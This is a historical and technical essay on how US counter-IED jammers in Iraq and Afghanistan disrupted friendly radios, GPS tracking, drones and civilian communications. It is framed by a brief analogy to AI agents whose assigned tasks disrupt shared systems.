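# How Counter-IED Jammers Blocked Friendly Military Radios, and What That Says About Deploying AI Agents

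## Radio-controlled bombs and the jammers rushed to stop them

The United States military began sending radio jammers to Afghanistan in late 2002 and to Iraq in 2003 to stop insurgents from setting off bombs by radio. These improvised explosive devices, or IEDs, were homemade and usually lay beside or under a road. A jammer swamps a receiver with radio energy so that it can't pick out the signal meant for it. The jammers protected convoys, but they also blocked the troops' own radios, position trackers and drone links, and fixing this took years. AI agents are AI systems that take actions through software tools with little step-by-step human direction. An agent doing the job its owner gave it can similarly disrupt other systems that depend on the same servers, databases or people.

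To make a radio-controlled bomb, a bombmaker hid an artillery shell or an old land mine by the road, with a radio receiver wired to its firing circuit. When a vehicle reached the bomb, someone watching from a distance sent a signal, and the receiver closed the circuit and set off the bomb. The transmitter could be an everyday object. *Improvised Explosive Devices in Iraq* (Wilson, 2005), a briefing for Congress, lists cell phones, garage door openers and remote-controlled toys.

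In *Warfighter Support* (2009), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counted 22 IED incidents against coalition forces in Iraq in June 2003. The monthly count passed 600 a year later and was above 2,000 by June 2006. The share of these bombs that used radio is less certain. General Thomas Metz, who commanded the multinational corps in Iraq in 2004 and 2005, recalled in the U.S. Army's *Joint IED Defeat Organization Steps Up Fight* that nearly every IED at the time used radio. The reporter Rick Atkinson put the share at 80 percent or more in some areas in *There was a two-year learning curve* (2007). His article is part of a Washington Post series that remains the fullest public account of the jammers. The series draws on more than 140 interviews, most of them anonymous, and ten serving or retired senior officers reviewed its findings for accuracy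 and security.

A jammer on a vehicle transmits on the frequencies that a bomb's receiver might be using, so that the receiver cannot make out the command to fire while the vehicle is close. It does not affect the explosive, so the bomb is as dangerous as before once the convoy has passed. The jammer blocks only the frequencies that someone has set it to cover. As Atkinson (2007) pointed out in *The IED problem is getting out of control*, when a jammer worked, the troops had no way of knowing that anyone had tried to kill them, which made it very hard for a patrol to judge whether its jammer was any good.

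### Barrage and reactive jammers

The military fielded two basic designs. A barrage jammer, which soldiers also called an active jammer, transmits constantly across a range of frequencies that its operators have chosen beforehand. It drowns out whatever signals are in that range, so it doesn't have to recognise the bomb's, which is very useful when nobody knows what the next trigger will look like. But the transmitter's power is limited, and the wider the range, the more thinly that power is spread. According to Army Technology, a trade publication, blocking the whole spectrum is often impossible, both because of this limit and because friendly forces need some of the bands for their own communications.

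A reactive jammer uses a receiver to scan the spectrum for suspect signals and transmits only when it detects one. *If you don't go after the network* (Atkinson, 2007) compares it to an ear straining to catch one whispered word in a crowded restaurant. This approach concentrates the available power on threats that have appeared. However, the jammer may not respond to a signal that its programmers did not anticipate, whereas a barrage jammer can block such signals. Buyers have therefore increasingly favoured a configurable mix of both methods, according to Asian Military Review's *Defeating the IED*.

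Programmable jammers of either design use a loadset, a file of settings that determines what to jam and how. Keeping the loadsets current took a lot of work. In early 2006 an Army intelligence officer in Baghdad logged the frequencies that bombmakers were using, and a Navy engineer matched them against 14 varieties of jammer. Specialists in the United States worked out new settings and e-mailed them back. Atkinson reported that the cycle took weeks and that the list of frequencies had changed again by the end of it.

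### From warehouse stock to Warlock

The first jammers were repurposed old equipment. In the summer of 2002, the American force in Afghanistan began to find a few bombs with radio triggers, but it had no jammer that could be mounted on a patrol vehicle. Bomb squads carried a weak, stationary one. The Secret Service had powerful jammers for presidential motorcades, but these were scarce and highly classified. Major General John Vines, who commanded the task force, told his subordinates that he would settle for a "30 percent solution", since that was better than zero.

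After a truck bomb killed 241 American troops in Beirut in 1983, the Navy developed a secret family of jammers to protect ships in foreign ports. By 2002 some of these were obsolete and sitting in a warehouse. Navy specialists at Indian Head, Maryland, reworked one of them into a vehicle jammer called Acorn. Several dozen reached Bagram Air Base in November 2002, 45 days after the first request. Somebody reportedly mounted one on a water truck that never left the base. A retired Navy captain told Atkinson that the designers had expected Acorn to last six months before the bombmakers worked out how to defeat it. The force in Afghanistan eventually received more than 2,000 and was still using them in 2007.

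The Army adapted its jammer from Shortstop, a footlocker-sized device from 1990 that protected troops against artillery. Some shells carry a fuse that uses radio to sense the ground and explodes the shell just above it. Shortstop caught that signal, altered it and sent it back, so that the shell exploded too early. *More on Warlocks Tricks* (2004) includes a description of this method by EDO, the defence firm that made Shortstop. The Army had almost 300 Shortstops in storage. Engineers at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, gave them different chips and a modified ham radio antenna, and named the result Warlock Green, after the miniature kitchen witches that one engineer's wife collected.

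Five Warlock Green jammers went to Kuwait in time for the March 2003 invasion of Iraq because American planners feared that Iraqi forces had wired the southern oil wells with radio-controlled charges. That fear proved unfounded, but within months the jammers were needed against roadside bombs. By late summer almost 100 Warlocks had deployed, at about $100,000 each. A second Navy jammer, originally designed to protect four-star officers, was also arriving, with six at first, then 30, and eventually 300. That August, Colonel Bruce Jette, who ran the Army's Rapid Equipping Force, told a Fort Monmouth engineer that "eventually we're going to need a jammer on every vehicle."

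Microwave Journal's *Road Hazards Countering IEDs in Iraq* later quoted an executive at a rival jammer firm as saying that IEDs "weren't really in the war plan". Large Warlock orders began only near the end of 2003. By late spring 2004, more than 500 mobile jammers had reached Iraq. According to Atkinson, the plan then was to send as many jammers of any kind as possible while engineers developed a single powerful model to replace them all.

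### Buying in a hurry

American weapons normally go through a long process of requirements, development, testing and budgeting. An urgent operational need is a commander's formal request that lets equipment skip parts of this process. In the Army, a commander in the field filed an Operational Needs Statement. The Army's Rapid Equipping Force, created in 2002, then looked for equipment that already existed or nearly did. The Marine Corps had its own request form, and its requests concerning roadside bombs rose from 2 in 2002 to 26 in 2004. It added an urgent version of the form, and Marine officials told GAO that equipment sometimes arrived within several weeks.

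The Pentagon's counter-IED task force reportedly spent $378 million on jammers between 2003 and November 2005. Wilson noted that such purchases had traditionally relied on money that Congress added or on transfers between accounts, rather than on a line in the annual budget.

Each service and community bought the jammers that suited it. Special forces favored the Mobile Multi-Band Jammer, while the Marines favored ICE and then a modified version, MICE. Jette had a New Mexico firm build 13 prototypes of another vehicle jammer in six weeks for $350,000, and hundreds more followed. Warlock Red, which was related to Warlock Green and came from the same maker, began arriving in large numbers in the summer of 2004. Members of Congress encouraged this variety, telling the task force to take risks, expect failures and fund several competing jammers at once.

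In August 2004 General John Abizaid, who as head of Central Command was responsible for both wars, openly set a low standard of proof. He told his staff that he would accept any device or technique with a better than even chance of success, which became known as the "51 percent solution". He added, to the head of the task force, "I've got the greatest testing ground in the world in Iraq." With bombs going off at nearly 15 a day on average, this was a defensible bet, and he was asking more of the equipment than Vines had two years earlier. But the percentage was a guess about whether a device would work against bombs, and it didn't account for what the device might do to everything else on the vehicle.

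Attempts to slow down and standardise met resistance. On December 1, 2004 the Army told industry that it would phase out the Warlock and buy one common jammer, called Duke. EDO signalled layoffs within days. Representative Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, blocked an Army request to move $2 billion between accounts until the Pentagon agreed to keep the Warlock line open. His staff director reasonably argued that Duke was unproven and its first tests had been inconclusive, while Warlock worked within its limits. Atkinson recounted that on January 13, 2005 the Army ordered another 1,440 Warlocks, half Green and half Red, for $56 million. Two months later its vice chief of staff, General Richard Cody, announced that it was buying over 8,000 jammers. According to *Army Snaps Up Jammers*, a report on Military.com, Cody called them "no silver bullet" but said they had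 contributed to a 40 percent drop in IED casualties. Better armour and training were arriving in the same months, so the jammers' share of that drop is unknown.

Soldiers on foot still had no jammers. *You can't armor your way out of this problem* (Atkinson, 2007) reports that Hunter was aghast to learn that the thousands of jammers already sent abroad all needed a vehicle to carry them. On April 30, 2005, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld granted the Army "rapid acquisition authority", which let it bypass the usual process and choose the maker of a portable jammer within 15 days. The Pentagon planned to buy 10,000 at $1,000 each. Wilson did not name the device, but the date and purpose fit Warlock Blue, a small jammer that Hunter pushed into the field at about that time. A later portable system, also urgently requested, reached Iraq in 2007, but troops made little use of it because they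 found it too heavy to carry on top of body armour.

### The task force that became JIEDDO

The office at the centre of this buying grew almost as fast as the bombing. It started in October 2003 as the Army IED Task Force, with $20 million, a small staff in the Pentagon basement and field teams of former special operators. Its director, Brigadier General Joseph Votel, expected the job to take six to eight months. In June 2004 Abizaid asked the Pentagon for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In July Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz turned the Army's group into a task force for all the services. Its budget rose to $100 million and then, in 2005, to $1.3 billion.

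In February 2006 the Pentagon made the task force permanent as the Joint IED Defeat Organization, or JIEDDO, with about $3.7 billion. Montgomery Meigs, a retired four-star general, was by then in charge. JIEDDO was supposed to coordinate every counter-IED effort in the department. A military survey in spring 2004 had already found at least 132 government agencies working on the problem. GAO criticized how JIEDDO was created, because officials had never systematically checked which existing bodies already did similar work. Many of those bodies continued and expanded after JIEDDO arrived. Ground-based jammers did get a single manager in 2006, when the Pentagon put the Navy in charge of them. By then the military called them CREW, for Counter Radio-Controlled IED Electronic Warfare.

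### Duke, Chameleon and the CVRJ

Duke, the common jammer meant to replace the many different models in use, was a reactive design. Syracuse Research Corporation, a nonprofit, won the contract in June 2005 and completed the first unit that November. Adjustments and further tests delayed it, and the first Dukes went overseas in February 2006.

The Marines had not waited, because they were losing many people in Anbar province and some of their officers suspected that the Army would keep the best equipment for itself. In November 2005 they bought 1,000 Chameleons, barrage jammers from the Canadian firm Med-Eng and its American partner General Dynamics. One retired Navy captain described the jammer's method as "blasting away, locking up everything." A $289 million contract in February 2006 raised the purchase to 4,000, and it later grew to 10,000. So in the month that the Army's standard jammer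 first deployed, the Marines committed themselves to one that worked on the opposite principle.

The Army's Duke at first struggled so badly in Iraq's crowded airwaves that by late spring 2006 officials considered scrapping it in favour of Chameleon, the Marines' choice. Its performance improved with help from Navy electronic warfare specialists, who began arriving that April, and by midsummer 2007 the Army had received 13,000 Dukes. Another 2,300 eventually went to Afghanistan to start replacing Acorn.

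The next generation, Spiral 2.1, came from EDO, under contracts worth more than $535 million for the first 7,450 of a planned 11,000 jammers. Its main vehicle set was the CREW Vehicle Receiver/Jammer, or CVRJ. After the contract award, engineers had to write at least 20 design-change proposals, two of them to make the jammer work properly in high temperatures. Army officials complained to GAO that they had too little say in those changes, although the Army fielded more of the jammers than any other service. The Army kept Duke as its principal system in the meantime.

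*The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War* (Shachtman, 2011) put the Pentagon's eventual purchases at more than 50,000 jammers for over $17 billion. The quantity is believable, since Atkinson had counted more than 30,000 in Iraq alone by 2007. The cost seems too high for hardware alone. It averages about $340,000 a jammer, against about $100,000 for an early Warlock Green, and the total is more than Congress gave JIEDDO for all its work in its first years. The total presumably includes development, upkeep and money from the services' own budgets.

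The jammers worked well against radio-controlled bombs, which made up less than half of all IEDs in Iraq by the summer of 2006 and about 10 percent by the autumn of 2007. But bombmakers switched to other triggers, and the total number of attacks kept rising. Atkinson reported one attack every 48 minutes in 2005, and 20,781 attacks in the first seven months of 2007, or one every 15 minutes.

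## How a jammer blocks a radio on its own side

A jammer can pass every test of whether it stops bombs and still make the radio beside it useless. Electromagnetic compatibility is the ability of devices to work in the same place without disrupting one another, so it can't be measured by testing a jammer alone. It depends on which radio is nearby, how far apart the two antennas are, which frequencies both devices use and how faint a signal the radio has to pick up. If any of these changes, the jammer may start to disrupt a radio it didn't disrupt before, even though both devices still work as they did.

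MITRE's *Receiver Interference Immunity* (2025), a study that the nonprofit research company wrote for the US government, describes a recent case of this in civil aviation. Radar altimeters measure an aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. When manufacturers designed the altimeters that were in service in 2020, the other transmitters near their band were either weak, or few and only occasionally on. That year the Federal Communications Commission opened a nearby band to 5G phone networks, which transmit at higher power, and the aviation industry warned that some existing altimeters lacked the filtering to cope with normal 5G signals.

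The problem is worse with a jammer, because it is designed to make receivers fail. A bomb's receiver and a soldier's radio both have to pick a signal out of background noise, so jamming that blocks one can also block the other.

Testing whether a jammer stops a bomb from being triggered therefore requires different measurements from testing whether it is compatible with other systems. *CREW Modeling of Effectiveness and Compatibility for Operational Test and Evaluation* (Sjoberg, Szymanski and colleagues, 2008) describes a simulator that the Naval Research Laboratory built for jammers. To judge whether a jammer works, the software compares the triggerman's signal with the jammer's at the bomb's receiver. That comparison does not include friendly radios. To judge compatibility, the laboratory had to extend the software to cover friendly communications, other American and allied jammers, and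 civilian systems. The Federal Aviation Administration used the software to check whether jammers being tested on American ranges would disturb air traffic communication and navigation.

The U.S. Army's 2009 field manual *Electronic Warfare in Operations* classified counter-IED jammers under "electronic attack". It put protecting a force from the harmful effects of its own transmissions under a separate division, "electronic protection".

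### Four routes into a receiver

In the common receiver design that MITRE describes, the antenna feeds a filter that removes frequencies far from the wanted one. An amplifier strengthens what remains, a mixer shifts it to a lower frequency, and further filters remove the neighbouring channels. The sharpest filters come last because they are easier to build at low frequencies. The amplifier comes before them, so it has to handle much more than the one channel the operator wants to hear.

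The simplest way for a jammer to block a radio is to transmit on the radio's channel. A barrage jammer does this to every channel in the frequency range it covers. A filter in the receiver can't help, because it would remove the wanted signal along with the jammer's. The operator may hear noise, but the radio can also go quiet, because an FM receiver tends to lock on to the stronger of two signals and suppress the weaker. The operator may then think that nobody is calling.

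A jammer can also block channels that it was never set to cover. Every transmitter emits some energy outside its intended frequency range, and every receiver admits some from neighbouring channels because its filter weakens those signals without eliminating them. A better filter in the radio keeps out more of the energy in neighbouring channels, but only a change to the jammer can remove the energy it emits in the radio's own channel. *Tactical Consequences of Radio Spectrum Out-of-Band Properties*, a paper on military radios, reports that how much a radio transmits and admits outside its own channel determines how close together combat vehicles can operate.

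A jammer can overload a radio without transmitting anything on the radio's channel. The amplifier in the radio's receiver has a maximum output. When a powerful signal on another frequency drives it to that limit, it distorts the faint wanted signal, amplifies it less and adds more noise. Engineers call the resulting loss of sensitivity desensitization. It is common on vehicles because the jammer and the radio are so close together. With nothing in the way, the power that a receiver picks up quadruples each time its distance from the transmitter halves. MITRE calculates that a one-milliwatt transmitter a metre away is as strong at the receiver as a one-kilowatt transmitter a kilometre away.

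An overloaded amplifier also creates signals at frequencies that nobody transmitted, an effect called intermodulation. When two strong signals at frequencies f₁ and f₂ mix inside it, new signals appear at 2f₁ − f₂ and 2f₂ − f₁, among other frequencies. For example, if channels are evenly spaced and numbered in order, strong signals on channels 40 and 45 produce new ones on channels 35 and 50. A radio tuned to channel 35 then suffers interference even though no transmitter is using that channel, and someone who looks up which jammer covers it will find none.

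Some interference bypasses a radio's filters. Circuits inside the radio pick up strong fields directly rather than through the antenna, and signals leak between parts that the designer never meant to connect. According to MITRE, small, light and cheap equipment is the hardest to protect because better filtering and shielding add weight, size and cost.

Several of these effects can occur at once between the same two neighbouring radio systems. In the late 1970s, the Federal Aviation Administration began receiving complaints that FM music stations were disturbing aircraft navigation and voice radios in the adjacent band. Investigators found that the stations' output spilled into the aircraft band, that signals from two or more stations mixed inside the aircraft receivers, and that strong stations desensitized those receivers. Solving most of the problem required both receivers that better resisted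 interference and official screening of new stations.

Military engineers had studied the problem before that. In tests reported in 1973, the Defense Department's Electromagnetic Compatibility Analysis Center (ECAC) ran six voice radios at one site under 25 different frequency assignments. The engineers recorded interference from adjacent signals, stray emissions, stray responses and mixtures of two and three signals. A computer model predicted these measurements accurately enough to forecast how well the radios would work together. The physics is the same for a jammer, but the tests used ordinary radios on known channels, which is an easier case than a jammer covering a wide range.

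### A worked example

The powers involved differ by factors of billions, so engineers state them in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so 20 dB is a factor of a hundred and 60 dB is a factor of a million, while 3 dB is roughly a doubling. Adding decibels is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. Power in dBm is measured relative to one milliwatt, so 0 dBm is one milliwatt, 30 dBm is one watt, and negative values are less than one milliwatt.

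The figures in this example are invented round numbers. A vehicle carries a radio and a 10-watt barrage jammer. Somebody ten kilometres away calls the vehicle on a 5-watt radio. Both radio antennas are 2 metres above the ground.

| | Distant radio | Jammer on the same vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Power transmitted | 37 dBm (5 W) | 40 dBm (10 W) |
| Reduction because only part falls in the radio's channel | none | 36 dB |
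| Loss between the antennas | 148 dB | 20 dB |
| Power at the receiver, in its channel | −111 dBm | −16 dBm |

The distant radio's loss comes from the plane-earth formula, with the distance d and the antenna heights h₁ and h₂ in metres:

loss in dB = 40 log₁₀ d − 20 log₁₀ (h₁h₂)

For 10,000 metres and two 2-metre antennas this gives 160 − 12, or 148 dB. The formula accounts for the signal reaching the receiver both directly and by reflection off the ground. Over long distances the two nearly cancel, so the loss grows quickly. Urgent Communications' *Predicting coverage area is critical* gives the increase as 12 dB for each doubling of distance, compared with 6 dB in free space.

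The jammer has more power but spreads it over 100 megahertz. The radio's channel is 25 kilohertz wide, so only one part in 4,000 of that power falls within it. That is a reduction of 36 dB, which leaves about 4 dBm. The other assumption is that the positions of the two antennas on the vehicle provide 20 dB of isolation, so a hundredth of the jammer's power reaches the radio's antenna, which leaves about −16 dBm in the channel.

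So at the receiver, the jammer's signal is 95 dB stronger than the call, or about three billion times as powerful. Spreading its power thinly makes the jammer less effective against distant bombs but hardly helps the radio on the same vehicle.

Real conditions would change this figure. NTIA, the agency that manages the US federal government's use of spectrum, calculated in 2007 that two antennas 2 metres high can normally be 11.66 kilometres apart before the curve of the earth blocks the path between them, so 10 kilometres is just inside the limit on level ground. Hills and buildings would weaken the call further, while a wave that travels along the ground, which the formula leaves out, can strengthen reception between antennas this low. But an error of 10 or even 20 dB in either direction would not change the outcome, because the gap is 95 dB.

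Suppose engineers put a filter on the jammer's output that cuts its energy in the radio's channel by 60 dB, to a millionth of what it was. The remaining energy is still 35 dB, or about 3,000 times, stronger than the call. The remedies the military later tried included filters and having jammers and radios take turns.

The filter restores some of the radio's range, but not all of it. An example coverage map in Urgent Communications marks interference wherever the wanted signal is less than 6 dB stronger than the unwanted one. By that standard and the same formula, the unfiltered jammer cuts the radio's range from 10 kilometres to about 30 metres, though the formula is only a rough guide at such a short distance. The filter brings the range back to a little over 900 metres, which is enough to reach the next vehicle in a convoy but not a headquarters across town. Restoring the full 10 kilometres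 would take about 101 dB of filtering.

Even a perfect gap in the jammer's output at the radio's channel might not be enough. The jammer would still transmit nearly all of its 10 watts on the channels on either side. After the 20 dB of isolation, about 100 milliwatts would reach the radio's antenna, which is 131 dB stronger than the call. If the radio's first filter lets much of that through, the amplifier overloads and the radio loses the call, even though the jammer isn't transmitting on its channel.

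Turning down a transmitter's power does little to reduce interference. Ligado, a company that wanted to run a ground network beside the GPS band, cut the proposed power of its base stations from 1,585 watts to 9.5 watts, a reduction of only 22 dB. Federal agencies still objected that the network would interfere with GPS. A jammer's operators have much less room to cut power, because every decibel they cut also weakens the protection against bombs.

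### When the radio blocks the jammer

Radios can also interfere with jammers. In January 2007 the U.S. Navy's Naval Sea Systems Command asked industry for equipment that would let jammers and "blue force" (friendly) radios work in the same vehicle and in adjacent ones. Its *Request for Information (RFI)/Market Survey for Blue Force Communications Interference Mitigation Capability* (2007) said that transmitting radios interfered with the jammers "to the extent that the CREW systems become ineffective."

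A radio's interference with a jammer is easiest to understand in a reactive jammer, which contains a receiver that can fail in the same ways as a radio's. In the invented example, the vehicle's own radio might also transmit at 5 watts. With 20 dB of isolation, about 50 milliwatts would reach the jammer's antenna while the jammer was scanning for signals that could be billions of times weaker. The receiver may overload and miss the triggerman's signal. Or the jammer may classify the friendly transmission as suspect and jam it, which blocks the radio and uses power meant for jamming bomb triggers. A barrage jammer avoids these faults because it doesn't need to detect signals, but its output stage can still pick up a strong signal from a nearby antenna and mix it with its own.

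This direction was more dangerous for the troops. A crew knows something is wrong when it can't reach anyone on the radio, but it gets no sign of whether its jammer is still protecting it.

A week later, SAM Daily (2007), a listing of federal contract announcements, carried a Navy notice with a rewritten background paragraph. It no longer mentioned lost communications or ineffective jammers, and said instead that rising demand for spectrum had created a need for jammers to be "highly compatible" with radios.

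### The deadly embrace

Jammers also interfere with one another. Navy SBIR's *Interoperability and compatibility techniques for Counter Radio controlled IED Electronic Warfare (CREW)* (2008), a call for research proposals from small businesses, lists three problems: jammers affect radios, radios affect jammers, and jammers close together affect each other. Electronic fratricide is the general term for a force disrupting its own electronics with its own transmitters. Government Executive's *Mixed Signals* (2007) reported that the military used the term "CREW fratricide" when several jammers cancelled out each other's signals and left troops unprotected.

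Jammers can't literally have "cancelled out" each other in every case. When two barrage jammers transmit noise over the same frequency range, their powers add up, and a bomb's receiver picks up more noise. Jammers are more likely to make each other less effective when at least one is reactive, because a reactive jammer depends on what it receives.

Suppose a vehicle with a reactive jammer pulls up beside a friendly one with a barrage jammer. The reactive jammer scans the spectrum, detects the barrage jammer's strong signal on a frequency a trigger might use, and transmits against it. Because the barrage jammer keeps transmitting, the reactive jammer keeps responding, which leaves it less power and less scanning time for a real trigger on another frequency.

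Two reactive jammers can cause a worse problem by setting each other off. A stray signal triggers the first jammer. The second detects the first one's transmission, classifies it as a threat and responds, and the first then responds to the second. Each jammer keeps the other transmitting, even if the stray signal has long since stopped. This loop is called the "deadly embrace". Both jammers are working properly and following their loadsets, and testing either one alone would not reveal the problem because the loop requires both.

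Something like this happened in Iraq. Lieutenant General Walter Buchanan, who commanded Central Command's air forces, told *Aviation Week* that a "smart system" for jamming IEDs "found itself fighting with another smart electronic system." Wave Farm's *U.S. frequency jamming in Iraq* (2007), a copy of a Defense Tech blog post, includes the remark. The two systems had locked on to each other, and Buchanan blamed a lack of coordination. He didn't name either system or say whether the second was a jammer, so this may not have been a deadly embrace in the strict sense, but it had the same structure.

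### How many combinations there are to check

If compatibility has to be checked for each pair of devices, the number of checks grows faster than the number of devices. The 14 varieties of jammer in use by early 2006 make 91 pairs (14 × 13 ÷ 2). The U.S. Navy's request listed eight common transceivers, two tracking systems and GPS receivers, which makes eleven kinds of friendly radio. Rounding that down to ten adds 140 pairs of a jammer and a radio (14 × 10), for a total of 231.

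Each new type of jammer has to work beside every radio and jammer a force already has, so later types require more checks. In a force with ten kinds of radio, the first type of jammer creates ten pairs to check, while the fifteenth creates 24, ten with radios and 14 with other jammers. Testing how well a jammer stops bombs, though, takes about as much work for the fifteenth type as for the first. Buying several competing jammers at once, as members of Congress had urged, was a sensible hedge against any one of them failing, but it also multiplied the combinations to check.

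Even 231 is an undercount, since a pair may be compatible in one arrangement and incompatible in another. Sjoberg and colleagues modelled the antenna together with the body of the vehicle, because the metal changes the directions in which the antenna transmits. Moving an antenna from one corner of a roof to another can change whether two devices are compatible, and so can a new loadset. If each jammer has only three loadsets and each device has only two possible antenna positions, the 231 pairs become 4,956 cases. Two jammers of the same type can also disturb each other, which adds 14 pairs to the original count. Intermodulation adds 910 combinations of three devices, because signals from any two of the 14 jammer types might mix inside any of the ten radios.

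Engineers would not have had to test all of these combinations in the field. Some devices use frequencies so far apart that a calculation can rule out most kinds of interference, and others are never near each other because different units carry them. The simulator helped because it could run through many combinations of settings quickly and under identical conditions, which an outdoor range can't offer. But engineers can safely leave out a combination only if they know it won't occur. GlobalSpec's *Robust Engineering* discusses co-site interference, in which a transmitter disrupts a receiver on the same vehicle or close by, and notes that designers can never fully determine how many transmitters at a command post or on a vehicle will be on at once.

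Specialists kept rewriting the loadsets to keep up with the bombmakers. Each new loadset changed what the jammer transmitted, so an earlier finding that the jammer and a particular radio could work side by side might no longer be true.

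## What the jammers disrupted and how troops responded

Troops in Iraq were complaining about interference by the winter of 2004–05. Atkinson reported that their jammers sometimes blocked radio calls, other jammers and Blue Force Tracking, the satellite-linked system that shows commanders where their own units are. Rear Admiral Arch Macy, commander of the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Washington, said this happened more than was acceptable, and that "acceptable is almost zero." An analysis by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps found that American troops in Iraq were also struggling to keep track of 82,000 radio frequencies, counting both jammers and communication channels.

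### Telling electronic fratricide from other failures

Electronic fratricide is a force's disruption of its own electronics. It can happen when the jammer and the radio are both working properly, and the term applies even if nobody dies. A jammer that has overheated, or that the crew has set up wrongly, leaves the radio working but fails to stop the bomb. Macy told Atkinson that troops would switch their jammers on "thinking they were protected when they weren't." A working jammer can also miss a bomb if the bombmaker has picked a signal outside its loadset.

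Enemy jamming looks just like fratricide to a crew, since the radio stops working either way. In Iraq and Afghanistan, though, the enemy was an unlikely cause. A later Army publication on DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes the Army as "practically alone" in the spectrum during two decades of combat, and says its units still jammed themselves.

Radio interference came from allied forces, the host country and commercial systems as well as American jammers, according to Paige Atkins, who directed the Pentagon's new Defense Spectrum Organization. Miles (2006) reported Atkins's talk in *Spectrum Summit focuses on warfighters' communication needs*. A dead radio in Baghdad therefore didn't prove that a jammer was the cause. A crew could check by switching off its own jammer, but that left the vehicle unprotected.

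### Convoy radios and the Navy's request

Convoy radios are the best documented case. Macy mentioned VHF radios, which Army vehicles mostly used to talk to one another. In Urgent Communications' *Army's jamming strategy blows up*, Stu Timerman, who directed the Army's Spectrum Management Office, said that because a jammer's "whole purpose in life is to reap havoc", "we're reaping havoc." Three years earlier, he said, soldiers had been "getting killed left and right" and the Army had needed to get something into the field.

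The firmest official statement came in January 2007 from the Naval Sea Systems Command, which managed the jammer programme for all the services. According to Route Fifty's *Counter-IED systems jam tactical comms in Iraq*, the command said in a request to industry that jammers could cause the "loss of all communications" from tactical radios in the same place or nearby. It also warned that radios could make jammers ineffective.

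The Navy wanted a device weighing no more than five pounds that could protect vehicle and backpack radios in three bands. It also had to protect tactical satellite radios, Blue Force Tracking, GPS receivers and the Movement Tracking System, which the Army used to follow its supply trucks.

That limit was hard to meet, because better filtering and shielding add weight. Space was also short. Microwave Journal reported that an early Warlock took up the passenger seat of a Humvee, so the driver had to operate the jammer too. The month before the request, the same Navy command had ordered 3,800 wearable jammers from BAE Systems for $79.5 million, so it was adding transmitters while still looking for a way to keep the existing ones from blocking radios.

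### Tracking, GPS and satellite links

In March 2007, Government Executive reported that jammers disrupted Blue Force Tracking "to the point of complete loss." Each vehicle in the system gets its position from GPS and reports it over a satellite link, so a jammer that blocks either one can take the vehicle off the commander's map. Headquarters would then have to radio the crew for its position, and the same jammer might have blocked the radio too.

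The evidence on GPS itself is thinner. *Iraq Hones Army Electronic Warfare*, an article from AFCEA, an association of military communications professionals, says that the early jammers disabled GPS and Blue Force Tracking when switched on, and that satellite systems also suffered. But it describes no specific incident and doesn't attribute these statements to anyone. The Navy's list is weak support because it shows what the Navy wanted to protect, not what had already failed.

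### Drones and other jammers

By early 2006, jammers were also disrupting the radio links that controlled drones, according to Atkinson. Government Executive reported that some drones over Baghdad had crashed as a result, but did not say how many or what type.

Lieutenant General Walter Buchanan, the air commander who had described two "smart" systems locking on to each other, gave the only figures. In remarks reproduced by Wave Farm, he said that a Predator drone flying from Balad, the main American air base in Iraq, risked losing its control link 35 miles out. In Afghanistan, where the airwaves were less crowded, the distance was 120 miles. Because area grows with the square of distance, the Predator in Iraq could safely cover only about a twelfth as much ground. But Buchanan blamed all the communication systems using similar bands, so the jammers' share of that loss is unknown. Bomb squads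 also steered many of their robots by radio, which exposed the robots to the same risk, but these accounts include no case of a robot losing its link.

Jammers in the air also interfered with jammers on the ground. The Air Force's Compass Call, a converted C-130 transport, and the Navy's Prowler could block insurgents' radios and phones for miles around, but they could also disrupt the jammers that bomb squads relied on while they worked. According to the same account, bomb squads around Baghdad would sometimes stop work and go back to their bunks while Compass Call was operating. Somebody had noticed this conflict, and the squads could wait it out at the expense of working time, but a convoy already on the road couldn't simply stop and wait.

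### Iraqi phones and ambulances

Jammers also disrupted Iraqi civilians' communications, though this wasn't strictly fratricide because the civilians weren't part of the American force. The 2003 invasion and looters taking copper had destroyed most of the country's telephone lines. Atkinson described 27 million people relying instead on cellphones, walkie-talkies, satellite phones and long-range cordless phones. A jammer that blocked these devices cut off the only phone many of them had.

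AFCEA reported that jamming cut off civilians who depended on cellphones and that Red Crescent ambulance staff could not use their communications. Helicopters and other aircraft could be affected locally. Kruzel (2007), in *Army Upgrades Its Electronic Warfare Training*, quoted Colonel Laurie Moe Buckhout, who headed the Army's electronic warfare division, on who else was using the spectrum in Baghdad. Her example was parents arranging a taxi to take their sick son to hospital.

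The Joint Chiefs of Staff added a warning about this danger to American doctrine at about the same time, in January 2007. *Electronic Warfare* (2007) told planners that friendly jamming could deny essential services to local people and that this could cost lives. Its list of changes shows that the passage on unintended consequences was new since the previous edition, from April 2000. The warning is general and doesn't refer to any incident in Iraq, but it appeared after more than three years of jamming there.

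### Jam or talk

An electrical engineer who had worked as a contractor in both wars told Atkinson that for patrol leaders "it was either jam or talk". A patrol needed its radio to report an ambush, call a medical helicopter or warn the vehicle behind, but it also needed its jammer on all the time because nobody knew where the next bomb was.

At the December 2006 conference, Atkins described troops choosing between a jammer and the radio they would use to call in air support. Miles quoted him as saying that the aim was to keep troops from having to choose between "critical functions and protecting lives." Government Executive quoted him as saying, "We have had some folks who have had to make that decision," and reported that a commander might also have to give up radar.

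Many crews in Iraq turned their jammers off so they could communicate. General William Wallace, who led the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, acknowledged in March 2007 that soldiers had been doing this until recently, but claimed the problem was now solved, according to Route Fifty's *Army can now jam IEDs without disrupting communications* (2007). Other troops never switched the jammers on. Some distrusted them so much that they left them in their shipping containers, which a retired admiral called "technically stupid" and a terrible position to put troops in.

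Rumours made matters worse. Atkinson reported that by early 2006 troops were telling one another that jammers set off bombs. He gave no case in which a vehicle's jammer had done so, but in both wars Prowlers flew along roads transmitting signals intended to detonate bombs before a convoy arrived. Buchanan also said that his command coordinated its jamming when people were near a bomb to avoid setting it off by accident. A soldier who had heard about either practice had some reason to wonder whether his own vehicle's jammer could set off a bomb.

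Crews' own experience also encouraged them to switch the jammer off, because they could easily tell when it blocked their radio but not when it blocked a bomb. A crew that judged the jammer by what it could see and hear would underrate it, even if it was saving lives.

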